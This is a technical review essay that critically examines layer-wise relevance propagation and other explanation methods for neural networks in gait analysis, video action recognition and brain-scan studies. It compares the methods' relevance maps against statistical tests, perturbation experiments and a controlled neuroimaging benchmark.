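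The linear SVM again did about as well as the networks. The models differed significantly only in the last task, where the SVM beat the convolutional network by about three points.

All the models were good at separating patients from healthy people but poor at telling which joint was affected. The researchers made relevance maps only for the four tasks with an accuracy above 80 per cent, because they thought an unreliable model's maps might reflect noise. This was sensible, but it means the maps cover the easier task of detecting a disorder, whereas a doctor usually knows that the patient has a problem and wants to know where it comes from.

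The patient group also had a higher proportion of men, about 79 per cent compared with 45 per cent of the healthy group. The patients were six to eight years older on average, weighed more and walked 10 to 17 per cent more slowly. Slower walking changes the forces in anyone's gait, so a model could partly recognise patients by their speed. Slijepcevic and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for both speed and body mass. Slow walking is often a consequence of the disorder, so it is a less arbitrary cue than a copyright tag, but it gives little information about any particular joint. Comparing patients with healthy people who walk at the same speed would show how accurate the model is without this cue.

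### Scaling changed the maps but not the accuracy

The researchers trained every model twice, once on forces expressed only as a percentage of body weight and once after scaling each force component to a range from −1 to 1. The scaling significantly changed the relevance maps but not the accuracies.

Without scaling, nearly all the relevance was in the vertical force, especially in the two peaks and the dip between them on the affected side. With scaling, the fore-aft and sideways forces also had high relevance. The most relevant regions were at about 20 and 80 per cent of stance on both sides.

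Scaling the inputs changes what the model learns because the force components differ in size. Suppose the vertical force at some moment is 1.0 times body weight and the fore-aft force is 0.1. Without scaling, the fore-aft force needs a model weight ten times as large to contribute as much as the vertical force, and a penalty on large weights discourages this. Scaling removes the need for the larger weight. The different maps may therefore each describe their own model correctly.

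Scaling also affects how LRP divides the relevance. The vertical force is close to zero when the foot touches down and when it leaves the ground, and scaling turns these values into numbers near −1. The epsilon rule multiplies values by weights, so these inputs can receive a large share of the relevance after scaling. This might explain why the SVM and the fully connected network, but not the convolutional network, had high relevance in the first and last 5 per cent of the scaled vertical force. The finding puzzled the researchers, who suggest that unstable balance and measurement noise may be responsible.

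However, they also used a different rule in the convolutional network's first layer. This "flat" rule divides relevance equally among the inputs a filter covers, whatever their values. The contrast between the models could therefore come at least partly from the propagation rules. Applying the flat rule to the first layer of all three models would show whether it does.

Slijepcevic and colleagues tested whether the horizontal forces were necessary by setting them to zero and retraining the models. On scaled data, accuracy for knee disorders fell by 2.9 to 5.0 points, while accuracy for ankle disorders rose slightly. None of the changes was statistically significant. They infer that the curves contain redundant information, so a model retrained without some of its inputs can use the rest instead.

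That explanation of the data is convincing, but it leaves the original models untested, as did the retraining on filled-in lesions in multiple sclerosis. It also limits what a doctor can learn from a map. Two models recognised the same patients equally well, one almost entirely from the vertical force and the other from all three components, and neither map shows which forces the disorder had changed.

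### Comparison with a statistical test and an expert

No one knew which parts of the curves the models should have used, so the researchers looked for an outside standard. They chose statistical parametric mapping (SPM), which compares two groups of curves without using a classifier. The method works in three steps:

1. At each of the 101 time points, calculate a t-value, which is the difference between the groups' means relative to the variation within the groups.
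2. Work out how high a t-value smooth random curves would reach by chance. Neighbouring points are not independent, so this threshold takes the smoothness of the curves into account.
3. Mark the stretches of the curve in which the t-value exceeds the threshold as significantly different.

The researchers also converted the t-values into effect sizes, which do not depend on the choice of threshold. They compared these with the "total relevance" at each point, the sum of the absolute relevance for both classes. For the convolutional network that separated patients from healthy people, the correlation was 0.73 with scaling (about 53 per cent shared variance) and 0.61 without it (about 37 per cent).

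Most regions with high relevance also differed significantly between the groups, so the models seem to have used real differences rather than quirks of a few recordings. This overlap is weaker evidence that LRP explains the models correctly, because SPM describes the data and not the model, just as the atrophy maps in the Alzheimer's studies described the disease. A model can ignore some of the differences between the groups, and it can use a stretch of the signal that does not differ to cancel noise in another stretch.

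In the unscaled data, SPM detected significant differences in the horizontal forces, but the maps showed hardly any relevance there, which lowered the correlation. Slijepcevic and colleagues attribute this to the model, which made little use of those forces because their range was small. If they are right, the maps were correct despite the lower correlation, so the correlation cannot serve as a score for the quality of an explanation.

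As a second check, a clinical expert with more than ten years of experience in gait analysis assessed the maps and found that those for scaled data made clinical sense. They highlighted the loading response, when the leg absorbs the body's weight, and terminal stance, when it pushes the body forward. Pain, weakness or stiffness affects both phases. For hip disorders, the expert linked high relevance in the vertical force to cautious loading of the painful side. For knee disorders, high relevance across stance could reflect a knee that bends less freely. For ankle disorders, peaks in the fore-aft force could reflect a changed push-off.

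These interpretations are plausible, but the expert knew which disorder each map belonged to, and almost any part of stance has some connection with the hip, knee and ankle. The models' failure to tell the three disorders apart is another reason for caution, because the classifier should have scored better than about 50 per cent if the forces contained a clear signature of each joint. The study would have been stronger if several experts had tried to match unlabelled maps, including some false ones, to the disorders.

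The expert also saw relevance averaged over all the walks of a group. Such averages can show what a model generally uses, but a clinician would need a single patient's map to be reliable, and neither check tested that.

### Later clinical studies

The same Austrian researchers next studied cerebral palsy, a group of movement disorders caused by damage to the developing brain. They no longer used LRP. Slijepčević, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2022) built gaitXplorer, a visual tool that classifies patients' gait patterns and explains the result with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's last convolutional layer to highlight the parts of the input that mattered most for the prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Human Gait Analysis* (Slijepčević et al., 2023) compared several types of model on gait data from children with cerebral palsy and examined whether the learned features were clinically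 relevant.

The review *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* (Xiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists 302 patients for that study, with both joint angles and ground reaction forces as inputs. The move to joint angles addresses a limitation that the researchers had named in their earlier work. Forces under the feet result from the movement of the whole body, whereas a knee angle describes a single joint.

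Xiang and colleagues found 31 studies published up to October 2024 that met their criteria. Seven used LRP, more than used any other method designed for neural networks. Their subjects include Parkinson's disease, the freezing of gait it can cause, and multiple sclerosis. Only one of the 31 measured fidelity, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does, and that study used a variant of a method other than LRP. So for gait, almost all the evidence that LRP maps are correct is that they agree with expectations.

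The review's table also mistakenly lists the linear SVM used by Aeles and colleagues as a convolutional network. The error matters because a linear SVM's maps can be checked by multiplication alone, while a convolutional network's maps depend on the propagation rule.

An LRP relevance map shows which parts of the input a network used, while SPM finds where the classes differ. The map may leave out a large difference that the network did not need. Some of the applied papers blur this distinction. *Interpretable machine learning comprehensive human gait deterioration analysis* (2024) applies LRP to a convolutional network and describes the highlighted sections as, for example, those that vary most between classes. *Explainable AI for gait speed analysis from multimodal data fusion* (2026) gives a similar description.

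The gait-speed study also makes it hard to judge whether the networks were worth their added complexity. They combined data from several kinds of sensor, while the SVM and the other simple classifiers received only one set of features at a time. A network could therefore have done better because of the additional data rather than its depth.

Lan, Lempereur and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative comparison of explainable AI methods for interpreting deep learning–based classification*, went further than most in comparing explanations by measurement. They applied four explanation methods to networks that diagnose childhood gait disorders from joint movements, and whose accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 depending on the disorder. They found integrated gradients the most suitable of the four. They did not test LRP, so how it would rank is unknown.

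Lan and colleagues also report that models using only some of the highlighted features could be more accurate than models using all the data. This indicates that the explanations found informative features. It is weaker evidence that the explanations described the original networks correctly, since a feature can be useful to a new model even if the original one made little use of it.

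## What do video networks look at when they recognise an action?

Unlike a force plate, a video records a person's surroundings as well as their movement. A network can recognise swimming from the water and lane ropes alone, so it may label actions correctly without having learned much about movement. Researchers first used LRP on video to find when and where the evidence for an action appears, and later to separate movement from scenery.

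### Relevance in compressed video

The earliest of these studies explained a classifier that works on compressed video. Successive frames are nearly identical, so formats such as MPEG do not store every frame in full. Instead, for many blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, they store a motion vector, which records how far the block has shifted from one frame to another. Kantorov and Laptev (2014), in *Efficient feature extraction, encoding and classification for action recognition*, used these vectors because they are already in the file and take little computation to extract. Their software extracted features from 168 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for a leading method that calculates motion from the pixels, but its average precision on film clips was about four points lower. The vectors are not always accurate, because they are selected to keep the file small. A patch of blank wall, for instance,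 can match many other patches equally well.

The software summarises the motion in small volumes of the video, typically 32 × 32 pixels by 15 frames. In the simplest version, it counts how many vectors point in each of eight directions and how many show no motion. Each list of counts is a "descriptor". A Fisher vector then combines all the descriptors of a video by measuring how they deviate from typical ones, which a mixture of several Gaussian distributions represents. For Gaussian k, with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, it contains the entries

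u_k = 1/(N√π_k) · Σ_i q_ki · (x_i − μ_k) / σ_k

where x_i is one of N descriptors, q_ki is the degree to which it belongs to Gaussian k, and π_k is the weight of that Gaussian in the mixture. Further entries do the same for squared deviations. Finally, a linear SVM turns the Fisher vector into a score for each action.

*Analyzing Classifiers* had already introduced a way to propagate relevance back through a Fisher vector for photographs. Each entry of the vector receives its contribution to the SVM's score plus an equal share of the bias. An entry is a sum over descriptors, so the epsilon rule can divide its relevance among them. Each descriptor then spreads its relevance evenly over the pixels it covers. Suppose there is one Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two descriptors with values 3 and −1. The entry u is then (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, with contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 from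 the two descriptors. If the entry has a relevance of 2, the descriptors receive 3 and −1.

Srinivasan, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable human action recognition in compressed domain*, applied LRP to this type of video classifier. On HMDB51, a collection of short human-action clips, they found that a few frames often supplied most of the evidence. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show one of the examples, a video of sit-ups. The relevant blocks surround the person's upper body, and relevance is higher in frames where the body is moving up or down.

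The map looks right, but the classifier's input was only motion vectors, so it could not have used the colour of a gym mat or the shape of a bench. The example shows which movements contributed to the classification and when, but not what a classifier would do if it also received the images. Samek and colleagues tested their maps of photographs and texts by removing the parts marked as relevant, but report no such test for the video.

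### More relevance at both ends of a clip

Anders and colleagues were the first to use LRP to explain a neural network for video. They chose C3D, the network from *Learning Spatiotemporal Features* (2015), whose filters cover several successive frames as well as a patch of the picture. It had learned to recognise 487 sports by training on Sports-1M, a collection of about a million YouTube videos. Its input is a clip of 16 consecutive frames, or roughly half a second.

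In a clip of tumbling, relevance was concentrated on the athlete's hands, especially when they touched the trampoline, and the trees in the background received little. The main finding, however, concerned time. Anders and colleagues averaged each frame's share of the relevance over 1,000 test videos and fitted two curves to the result, where t is the number of the frame:

q(t) = B · t² + C · t + D

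l(t) = L · t + A

A positive B means the shares are lowest in the middle of the clip and rise towards both ends, which Anders and colleagues call the border effect. A positive L means later frames tend to have more relevance than earlier ones, which they call the lookahead effect.

For the trained network, LRP gave B = 0.0010, C = −0.0168 and D = 0.1085. The table shows the quadratic curve's values at three frames for this network and two controls, with frames numbered from 1 to 16. An even split of relevance would give each frame 0.0625.

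| Analysis | Frame 1 | Frame 8 | Frame 16 | Slope L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, trained network | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.096 | 0.0007 |
| Sensitivity analysis, trained network | 0.136 | 0.024 | 0.112 | −0.0012 |
| LRP, untrained network | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.042 | −0.0002 |

(The published coefficients are rounded, which makes the values for frame 16 uncertain by about 0.01.)

In the untrained network, the middle frames had the most relevance. Anders and colleagues explain that these frames have more connections to the output. For example, a filter that spans three frames covers frame 8 in three positions but may cover frame 1 in only two. Training reversed this pattern, so the border effect is not simply a product of the network's layout. Sensitivity analysis, which does not use LRP's propagation rules, showed an even stronger border effect, so the effect is unlikely to come from those rules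 alone.

The lookahead effect has much less support. The first and last frames differ by only about one percentage point, and sensitivity analysis gave the opposite sign. Anders and colleagues suspected that many videos open with a title screen, so they moved the clip further into each video in steps of eight frames. L was high for clips that started at offsets of 0, 8 or 16 frames, then stayed low up to an offset of 256. One video of dog sledding began with a title screen, and the network labelled it as American football. These results suggest that the effect mostly reflects how YouTube videos begin. Anders and colleagues still conclude that both effects come from the network trying to see past the ends of its clip.

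### Does better accuracy confirm the explanation?

Half a second is often too short to show a whole action. Anders and colleagues propose that the network compensates by relying on the frames closest to the missing parts of the video. If so, a clip that covers more time should show a weaker border effect. They tested this by changing the step size, the distance between successive frames of the input, without retraining the network. A step size of 2 takes every second frame, so the 16 input frames span 31 frames of the video. The step sizes ranged from 1/16, which repeats a single frame 16 times, to 32.

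The border effect was strong at small step sizes and shrank as the step size grew. At the normal step size of 1, the true sport was among the network's five highest-scoring predictions for about 60 per cent of videos. This top-five accuracy was about one percentage point higher at a step size of 2, then fell until the step size reached 16.

The network did slightly better with a longer view of the action, but this gain does not confirm the explanation of the border effect, because beyond a step size of 2 the border effect kept shrinking while accuracy fell. A simpler explanation of the accuracies is that a larger step adds context but also makes the movement faster and jerkier than in the training videos, and that the benefit outweighs the harm at a step size of 2 but not at larger steps.

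The repeated frame is harder to explain this way. When all 16 frames are identical, the first and last contain no clue to what happened before or after, yet the border effect was strong at small step sizes. The network might have learned to give more weight to the ends of a clip whatever they contain. Padding could also cause the effect. Convolutional networks often add blank frames before and after the clip so that the filters fit at its ends. A filter that detects change would then respond to the jump from blank to picture, even in a clip where nothing moves. With more real movement, these responses would make up a smaller share of the total.

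Anders and colleagues did not test the inference that padding causes the border effect, but it fits one of their examples, a nearly motionless video of a demolition derby in which the ends of the clip were particularly relevant. Padding the clip with copies of its first and last frames instead of blank ones would show whether the effect depends on the jump between blank and real frames.

The accuracy gain is also small. If Anders and colleagues measured it on the same 1,000 videos, it amounts to about ten more correct predictions. They chose the best of ten step sizes by looking at the results. C3D's developers reported 85.2 per cent on Sports-1M, probably in large part because they combined predictions from several clips of each video. The relevance maps suggested a useful experiment, though anyone could have tried different step sizes without them. *Understanding Patch-Based Learning of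 Video Data by Explaining Predictions*, a 2019 book chapter by Anders, Montavon and colleagues, again presents the border effect as a guide to choosing the step size.

### How far apart are the frames that a network combines?

Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, studied how several other convolutional networks use time. These networks make a prediction at each frame position and average the results, so the researchers could examine which frames influenced each prediction. They used contrastive LRP, which computes one map of the evidence for an action and another of the evidence against it. It subtracts the second map from the first and keeps only the positive differences. The researchers found the shortest run of frames around each position that contained 97.5 per cent of the relevance. If the run for frame 7 extends from frame 4 to frame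 11, the range for that frame is eight frames.

The table shows the average range for networks that received 16 frames spread evenly over the whole video. I3D, like C3D, has three-dimensional filters, while TAM2D processes space and time separately. Kinetics contains videos of everyday activities and sports. The videos in Something-Something show people handling objects, as in "putting something onto something", and the background provides little information about the action.

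| Network | Kinetics, accuracy (per cent) | Kinetics, range | Something-Something, accuracy (per cent) | Something-Something, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 72.5 | 6.6 | 62.2 | 8.2 |
| TAM2D | 73.1 | 4.9 | 63.0 | 7.3 |

TAM2D combined frames over a shorter range than I3D but was slightly more accurate. Across 15 models, the correlation between range and accuracy was practically zero on both datasets (−0.004 and −0.023). Giving a network 32 frames instead of 8 extended the range by only about two frames.

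Fan and colleagues checked the ranges with a test that did not use LRP. For the prediction at each position, they kept a window of frames around that position and replaced everything before and after the window with copies of its first and last frames. Accuracy stopped improving once the window reached about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something, close to the ranges from LRP. This is some of the best evidence that LRP correctly described a video network, because they changed the trained network's inputs and measured the effect. The test supports the length of the ranges, but not the relevance of any particular frame or pixel.

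Averaging may explain why the ranges are short. Even if each prediction covers only part of the video, the average includes all of it. When Fan and colleagues retrained TAM2D to predict from fewer positions, the range increased, and accuracy on Something-Something fell from 62.5 per cent with all 16 positions to 54.0 per cent with one.

On Something-Something, the middle frames contributed most, so a border effect is not universal. The results for Kinetics are unclear. According to the main text, frames at the beginning and end contributed more, but an appendix is inconsistent about whether this happened with evenly spaced or consecutive frames. Fan and colleagues suggest that the first and last frames of a consecutive run are likely to differ most from each other. That could explain a border effect in ordinary clips, but not in Anders and colleagues' repeated frames, which are identical.

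### Separating movement from appearance

A frame can be relevant because of what is in it or because of how it differs from its neighbours. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019). They used a version of C3D that was 75 per cent accurate on UCF-101, a collection of videos of 101 activities. They repeated each frame of a clip to make a motionless clip, then explained the network's score for the same activity to get the frame's spatial relevance. They subtracted this from the frame's relevance in the original clip and attributed the remainder, which they called temporal relevance, to motion.

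Suppose a small network takes one pixel from two frames as input, with brightness x1 = 1 in the first frame and x2 = 3 in the second. One neuron detects the change and computes ReLU(x2 − x1) = 2. Another measures overall brightness, x1 + x2 = 4, and the network's score is the sum of the two outputs, 6. Under the positive-only rule, x1 gets a relevance of 1, and x2 gets 5, of which 2 comes from the change detector and 3 from the brightness neuron. If both frames are copies of the second, the change detector outputs 0 and the brightness neuron outputs 6, of which x2 gets 3. Subtracting this 3 from the original 5 leaves 2, the change detector's contribution.

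In a real video of pull-ups, the original map highlighted most edges in the scene. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained on the man's head and torso, mainly at the top and bottom of the exercise, while relevance on the metal frame and a watermark became negative. In a tennis serve, the temporal relevance was on the ball and the player's upper body.

The subtraction is exact in the tiny network because its two neurons separate movement from brightness, but the layers of a deep network mix them. Hiley and colleagues acknowledge that their spatial and temporal parts do not add up to the original relevance. The network also classified the four frozen clips from the pull-up video as other activities, namely wall push-ups, a golf swing and, twice, a clean and jerk. The subtraction therefore compares the evidence for pull-ups in one clip with the evidence for pull-ups in another that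 the network assigned to a different activity.

The second paper, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, abandoned this method. It objects that the network had never learned from frozen clips, so explanations of them could not be trusted, and that every extra frame required another explanation. The new method, selective relevance, needs only the original map:

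1. Calculate how quickly the relevance at each pixel changes from frame to frame, using a standard edge-detection filter along the time axis.
2. Keep the relevance where this change exceeds a threshold, here four standard deviations, and set the rest to zero.

Hiley and colleagues applied it to 12,219 clips from 1,010 UCF-101 videos. As a check, they calculated optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, and measured what percentage of the relevant pixels were moving. The table shows this percentage before and after filtering, and how much of the original relevance the filter kept.

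| Explanation method | Moving, before | Moving, after | Relevance kept (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (as deep Taylor decomposition) | 27.8 | 41.1 | 10.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.2 | 36.1 | 2.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.9 | 45.8 | 36.9 |

Hiley and colleagues infer from the first two rows that around 90 per cent of the information relevant to the network's decision was stable over time and probably came from the context. The unfiltered maps highlighted trees and water, among other things.

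The figure of 90 per cent depends heavily on the threshold. In any set of numbers, at most one in sixteen can lie four or more standard deviations from the mean, so the filter was bound to discard the great majority of pixels in every clip, whatever the network had learned. Hiley and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold to the data. The filter also measures changes in relevance rather than movement. It treats a spinning wheel as static if the wheel stays relevant throughout a clip, and it treats flickering relevance on a still wall as motion. Some of the relevance on background edges may come from the propagation rule, since rules that count mainly positive contributions respond only weakly to a network's later layers.

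Agreement with optical flow is not a reliable way to choose between explanations. Guided backpropagation had the highest percentage of moving pixels, 47.5 per cent, without any filtering. Hiley and colleagues distrusted it because its maps overlapped with the LRP maps by only 2.8 per cent and with the Grad-CAM maps by 1.0 per cent. Also, if the network relied on the background, a correct explanation should highlight pixels that do not move.

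The frozen clips, despite their faults, are more direct evidence about the network, and they suggest that it relies less on static content. If nine-tenths of the evidence for pull-ups were static, the network should often have recognised them from a single frame, but it failed on all four frozen frames. Anders and colleagues likewise found that C3D made few correct predictions at the smallest step sizes. Frozen clips are unlike the training videos, and this difference could also have lowered accuracy. A fairer test would place the same moving person in front of a different background and measure how much the score falls.

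People's sense of which actions need movement does not reliably predict how I3D uses time either. Fan and colleagues compared the ranges over which I3D combined frames with a list of 18 Something-Something actions that people had judged impossible to recognise well without information about time. Only four of these were among the 18 actions with the longest ranges.

### How researchers explain current video models

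Transformers have since become a standard architecture for video, alongside convolutional networks. They divide a clip into patches, often spanning several frames, and exchange information between patches through attention. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) warns that a map of the attention weights is not automatically an explanation, since information also bypasses the attention heads through skip connections. It describes methods that instead propagate relevance through the whole transformer, using a rule based on deep Taylor decomposition, and display the result on image patches.

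Work on explaining video networks mostly uses methods other than LRP. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) surveys explanations for video recognition and names Grad-CAM and its variants, attention maps and perturbation, but not LRP. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks With Perturbation* (2021) presents a perturbation method meant to work with many architectures. In *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification* (2023), Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues mask a block of space and time and measure the change in the output. Perturbation methods need many runs of the network, but they measure the effect of removing evidence, which an LRP map can only suggest.

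*Emoception* (2026), which predicts changes in video game players' arousal from footage of their games, comes closer to LRP. For each layer of a video transformer, it weights the attention by gradients and scales every row of the resulting matrix to add up to 1. It then combines the matrices from the output back to the input and calls the result relevance. Because of the scaling, these values do not add up to the prediction score, so they are not relevance in LRP's sense. The paper contrasts its method with an earlier LRP-based one, which it describes as computationally intensive. That objection is weaker for newer versions of LRP that need less computation, such as AttnLRP.

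*Emoception* also shows a limit on any explanation of this kind of model. Each of its patches covers several frames, and the software copies the patch's relevance to all of them. A map can therefore look as detailed as the video without showing how relevance differs between neighbouring frames within a patch. This rules out an analysis like that of Anders and colleagues, which gave each of 16 frames a separate share of the relevance.

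Researchers are still developing LRP for transformers, but mainly on text and still images. Bakish and colleagues tested their rules for positional relevance on DeiT, an image transformer. Maps based only on position performed about as well as those from AttnLRP and covered whole animals, such as a snake or a shark, where AttnLRP highlighted scattered patches. In video, position includes the order of the frames, so these rules might help show whether a model uses that order.

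Other researchers have moved away from highlighting pixels. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* builds a model that describes what it has recognised as concepts in words, and *PCBEAR* (2025) explains actions using human poses as the concepts. A named pose is more informative than a red patch on an arm, which could mean the network used the arm's shape, its movement or the sleeve.

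## Do relevance maps show what the network really uses?

Researchers who apply LRP to brain scans or gait mostly check their maps against what they expect the network to use. A stricter test requires knowing in advance what evidence the network uses. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, using brain scans from about 45,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They designed prediction tasks in which the information needed was in one known part of the brain.

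Earlier benchmarks, including one by Oliveira and colleagues (2024), inserted artificial lesions into the images. Siegel and colleagues object that a network may then learn to detect the insertion instead of real anatomy, so they left the scans unchanged and altered the quantity the network had to predict. Kerstin Ritter, one of the senior authors, had used LRP herself in work with Böhle and colleagues on Alzheimer's disease and with Eitel and colleagues on multiple sclerosis.

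### A target that depends on one brain region

An ordinary measurement would not do as a target. A network asked for the volume of the hippocampus could estimate it from the ventricles or the size of the head, and a map that highlighted those would then be correct. Siegel and colleagues therefore corrected each measurement in three steps:

1. Collect measurements of the rest of the brain (99 for targets deep in the brain, 444 for targets in the cortex), leaving out everything related to the target region.
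2. Use principal component analysis to condense them into patterns that many regions share, such as overall brain size.
3. Predict the target from these patterns by linear regression and keep the residual, which is the part that the patterns cannot predict.

The corrected volume of the hippocampus measures how much larger or smaller it is than one would expect from the rest of the brain. The researchers corrected ten measurements of volume, thickness, surface area or brightness. They removed between 15 and 425 patterns, choosing the number by looking at where in the brain the corrected measurement still correlated with the scan.

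To check the result, they trained further networks on scans with the target region set to zero. The table shows R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for.

| Target | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, region removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
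| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Without the target region, the networks could predict almost nothing, except when that region was the brain stem. The paper says in one place that the researchers also removed 20 millimetres of tissue around each region, and in another that they removed 2. If it was 20, tissue just outside a region could still be informative, because they removed that too.

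### Four stages and three measures

The corrected measurements are the first of four stages, each more realistic and less controlled than the last. In the second, the networks had to diagnose two "artificial diseases". A person counted as having the first disease if, after correction, the gyrus rectus was large and the caudate small. The networks classified 83 and 80 per cent of people correctly. This is a modest success, because labelling everyone healthy would have been correct for about 75 per cent.

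In the third stage, networks estimated the total volume of white matter lesions, a real sign of disease, from FLAIR scans (R² = 0.93), and the relevance maps were checked against outlines of each person's lesions. The fourth stage was brain age, where nobody knows which regions the maps should highlight. The researchers ranked 101 regions by relevance and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. Other brain studies had relied on the same kind of comparison with the literature, so this stage is weaker evidence than the first three.

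To score the maps, Siegel and colleagues ignored the sign of the relevance, smoothed each map and kept only the highest 1 per cent of values. They used three measures:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the relevance inside the target region divided by the total. If 7 of 10 units lie inside, it is 70 per cent.
- The true positive rate is the percentage of cases in which the target was among the three most highlighted regions.
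- The false positive rate is the percentage of cases in which the map gave high relevance to areas more than two centimetres from the target. "High" means above the 99th percentile of the values in and near the target.

### What LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad highlighted

SmoothGrad, the method that did best, adds random noise to a scan 20 times and averages the resulting gradients, so it is a form of sensitivity analysis. All four versions of LRP use the epsilon rule in the final layer. They differ in the rule for the lower layers and in whether the first layer uses the flat rule, which ignores voxel brightness. The table shows false positive rates in per cent.

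| Target | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1, flat first layer | Positive-only | Positive-only, flat first layer | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 28 | 11 | 45 | 25 | 1 |
| Putamen, brightness | 48 | 26 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| Caudate, volume | 53 | 29 | 59 | 38 | 0 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 68 | 41 | 72 | 44 | 0 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 98 | 86 | 99 | 94 | 4 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 83 | 63 | 86 | 73 | 22 |
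| Orbital gyrus, area | 32 | 26 | 35 | 23 | 5 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 22 | 8 | 15 | 9 | 2 |

Every version of LRP had a higher false positive rate than SmoothGrad on every target. The false positives often formed patterns on both sides of the brain that a doctor could easily mistake for a widespread effect of disease.

Grad-CAM failed differently, by missing the target region. SmoothGrad placed the correct region among its top three in at least 99 per cent of cases for each of the eight targets. Grad-CAM did so in 84 per cent of cases for the caudate, 6 per cent for the hippocampus, and none for the putamen or the short insular gyrus. Taking the Grad-CAM map from an earlier layer improved results for some regions and worsened them for others.

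SmoothGrad also had significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than Grad-CAM and every version of LRP, and it located the white matter lesions best. The networks were 3D versions of ResNet-50. When the researchers repeated the main analysis with another architecture, DenseNet-121, the pattern was the same.

Wang and colleagues' artificial test with a brightened hippocampus had given a similar result, with integrated gradients locating the hippocampus more accurately than LRP did. The two studies are not fully independent, because Ritter and Mohamad Habes worked on both.

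### Is all relevance outside the target an error?

Siegel and colleagues treat relevance outside the target region as a failure of the explanation method, which is too strict because they correct the target for brain size. Suppose x1 is the size of a region, x2 is the size of the whole brain in comparable units, and the corrected target is x1 − x2. A network can learn exactly this formula. Brain size alone doesn't predict the target, so the network can't make the prediction without the region, but it still uses x2 every time. If x1 is 5 and x2 is 3, the basic rule gives them relevances of 5 and −3. These relevances are exactly right, but the explanation's relevance mass accuracy is only 5/8.

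An input like x2 is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the target by itself but helps the model cancel unwanted variation in another input. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's supplement that the correction creates suppressor variables, but they argue that, in medicine, an explanation should highlight the regions directly related to the target. That is a reasonable preference about what is useful, but it does not address what the network uses.

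But suppressor variables cannot account for most of LRP's false positives. The gradient of x1 − x2 is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so SmoothGrad should have highlighted them too, but in the same networks it rarely highlighted anything far from the target. Gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP with the basic rule in every layer, also performed strongly. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the problem is rules that people had selected for photographs, and that LRP itself is not fundamentally flawed.

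They suggest that those rules might go wrong in three ways. The rules may draw relevance towards sharp edges between tissue and fluid, they reduce or discard opposing contributions, and they may magnify relevance where voxels have extreme values. The second problem occurred in the network small enough to work by hand, where the positive-only rule gave relevance to an input that cancelled out of the result.

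The false positive rates give some support to the third explanation. Switching the first layer to the flat rule lowered the rate for all eight targets with both sets of rules. The average fell from 54 to 36 per cent with α = 2, β = 1, and from 56 to 42 per cent with the positive-only rule. Extreme brightness may therefore cause part of the problem, but the remaining rates are many times higher than SmoothGrad's 4 per cent. The researchers used the default settings of a software library developed by people close to LRP's inventors, and did not tune the rules for brain scans. Better rules may exist, but most published brain studies used rules much like the ones that failed.

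### The ranking reversed on photographs

Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs from the ImageNet collection, using a two-dimensional ResNet-50 and counting the outline of the labelled object as the right answer. This time, LRP and Grad-CAM had high relevance mass accuracy, and SmoothGrad scored lower. They see this as evidence of a mismatch between photographs and brain scans. People had refined LRP's rules until the maps of photographs showed clean objects with crisp edges, whereas the useful information in a brain scan may be a gradual change in brightness.

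The photographs are a much weaker test than the brain scans because an outline shows where the object is, not what the network uses. Samek and colleagues found in 2016 that the surroundings can supply much of the evidence for chairs and sofas. A method that traced the main object in every picture would score well even if it ignored the network. The reversal therefore shows that success on photographs is a poor guide to performance on brain scans, but it does not establish that LRP is more accurate than SmoothGrad for photographs.

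### Opposite accounts of the ventricles

The choice of method can also reverse a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from FLAIR scans, then compared its relevance maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and for similar healthy people. Multiple sclerosis enlarges the ventricles, as ageing does. In the maps from LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the ventricles contributed more to a high age estimate in patients than in controls, as if the network treated the effects of the disease as ageing. In the maps from SmoothGrad, gradient times input and DeepLIFT (a method that compares each scan with a reference image), the ventricles contributed less in patients, as if the network had learned to discount the enlargement. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network trained from a different random start.

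Both accounts can be true if the methods measure different things, although the researchers argue that they cannot. Suppose the age estimate rises with ventricle size x until x reaches 3 and then stays constant, which a network can compute as x − ReLU(x − 3). For a patient with x = 5, the estimate is 3. A slightly smaller ventricle would not change it, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. The positive-only rule gives the ventricle a relevance of 3, which is how much the estimate would fall if x were zero. The first result would mean that the ventricles do not matter in this patient and the second that they account for the whole estimate, and each would be correct for what its method measures.

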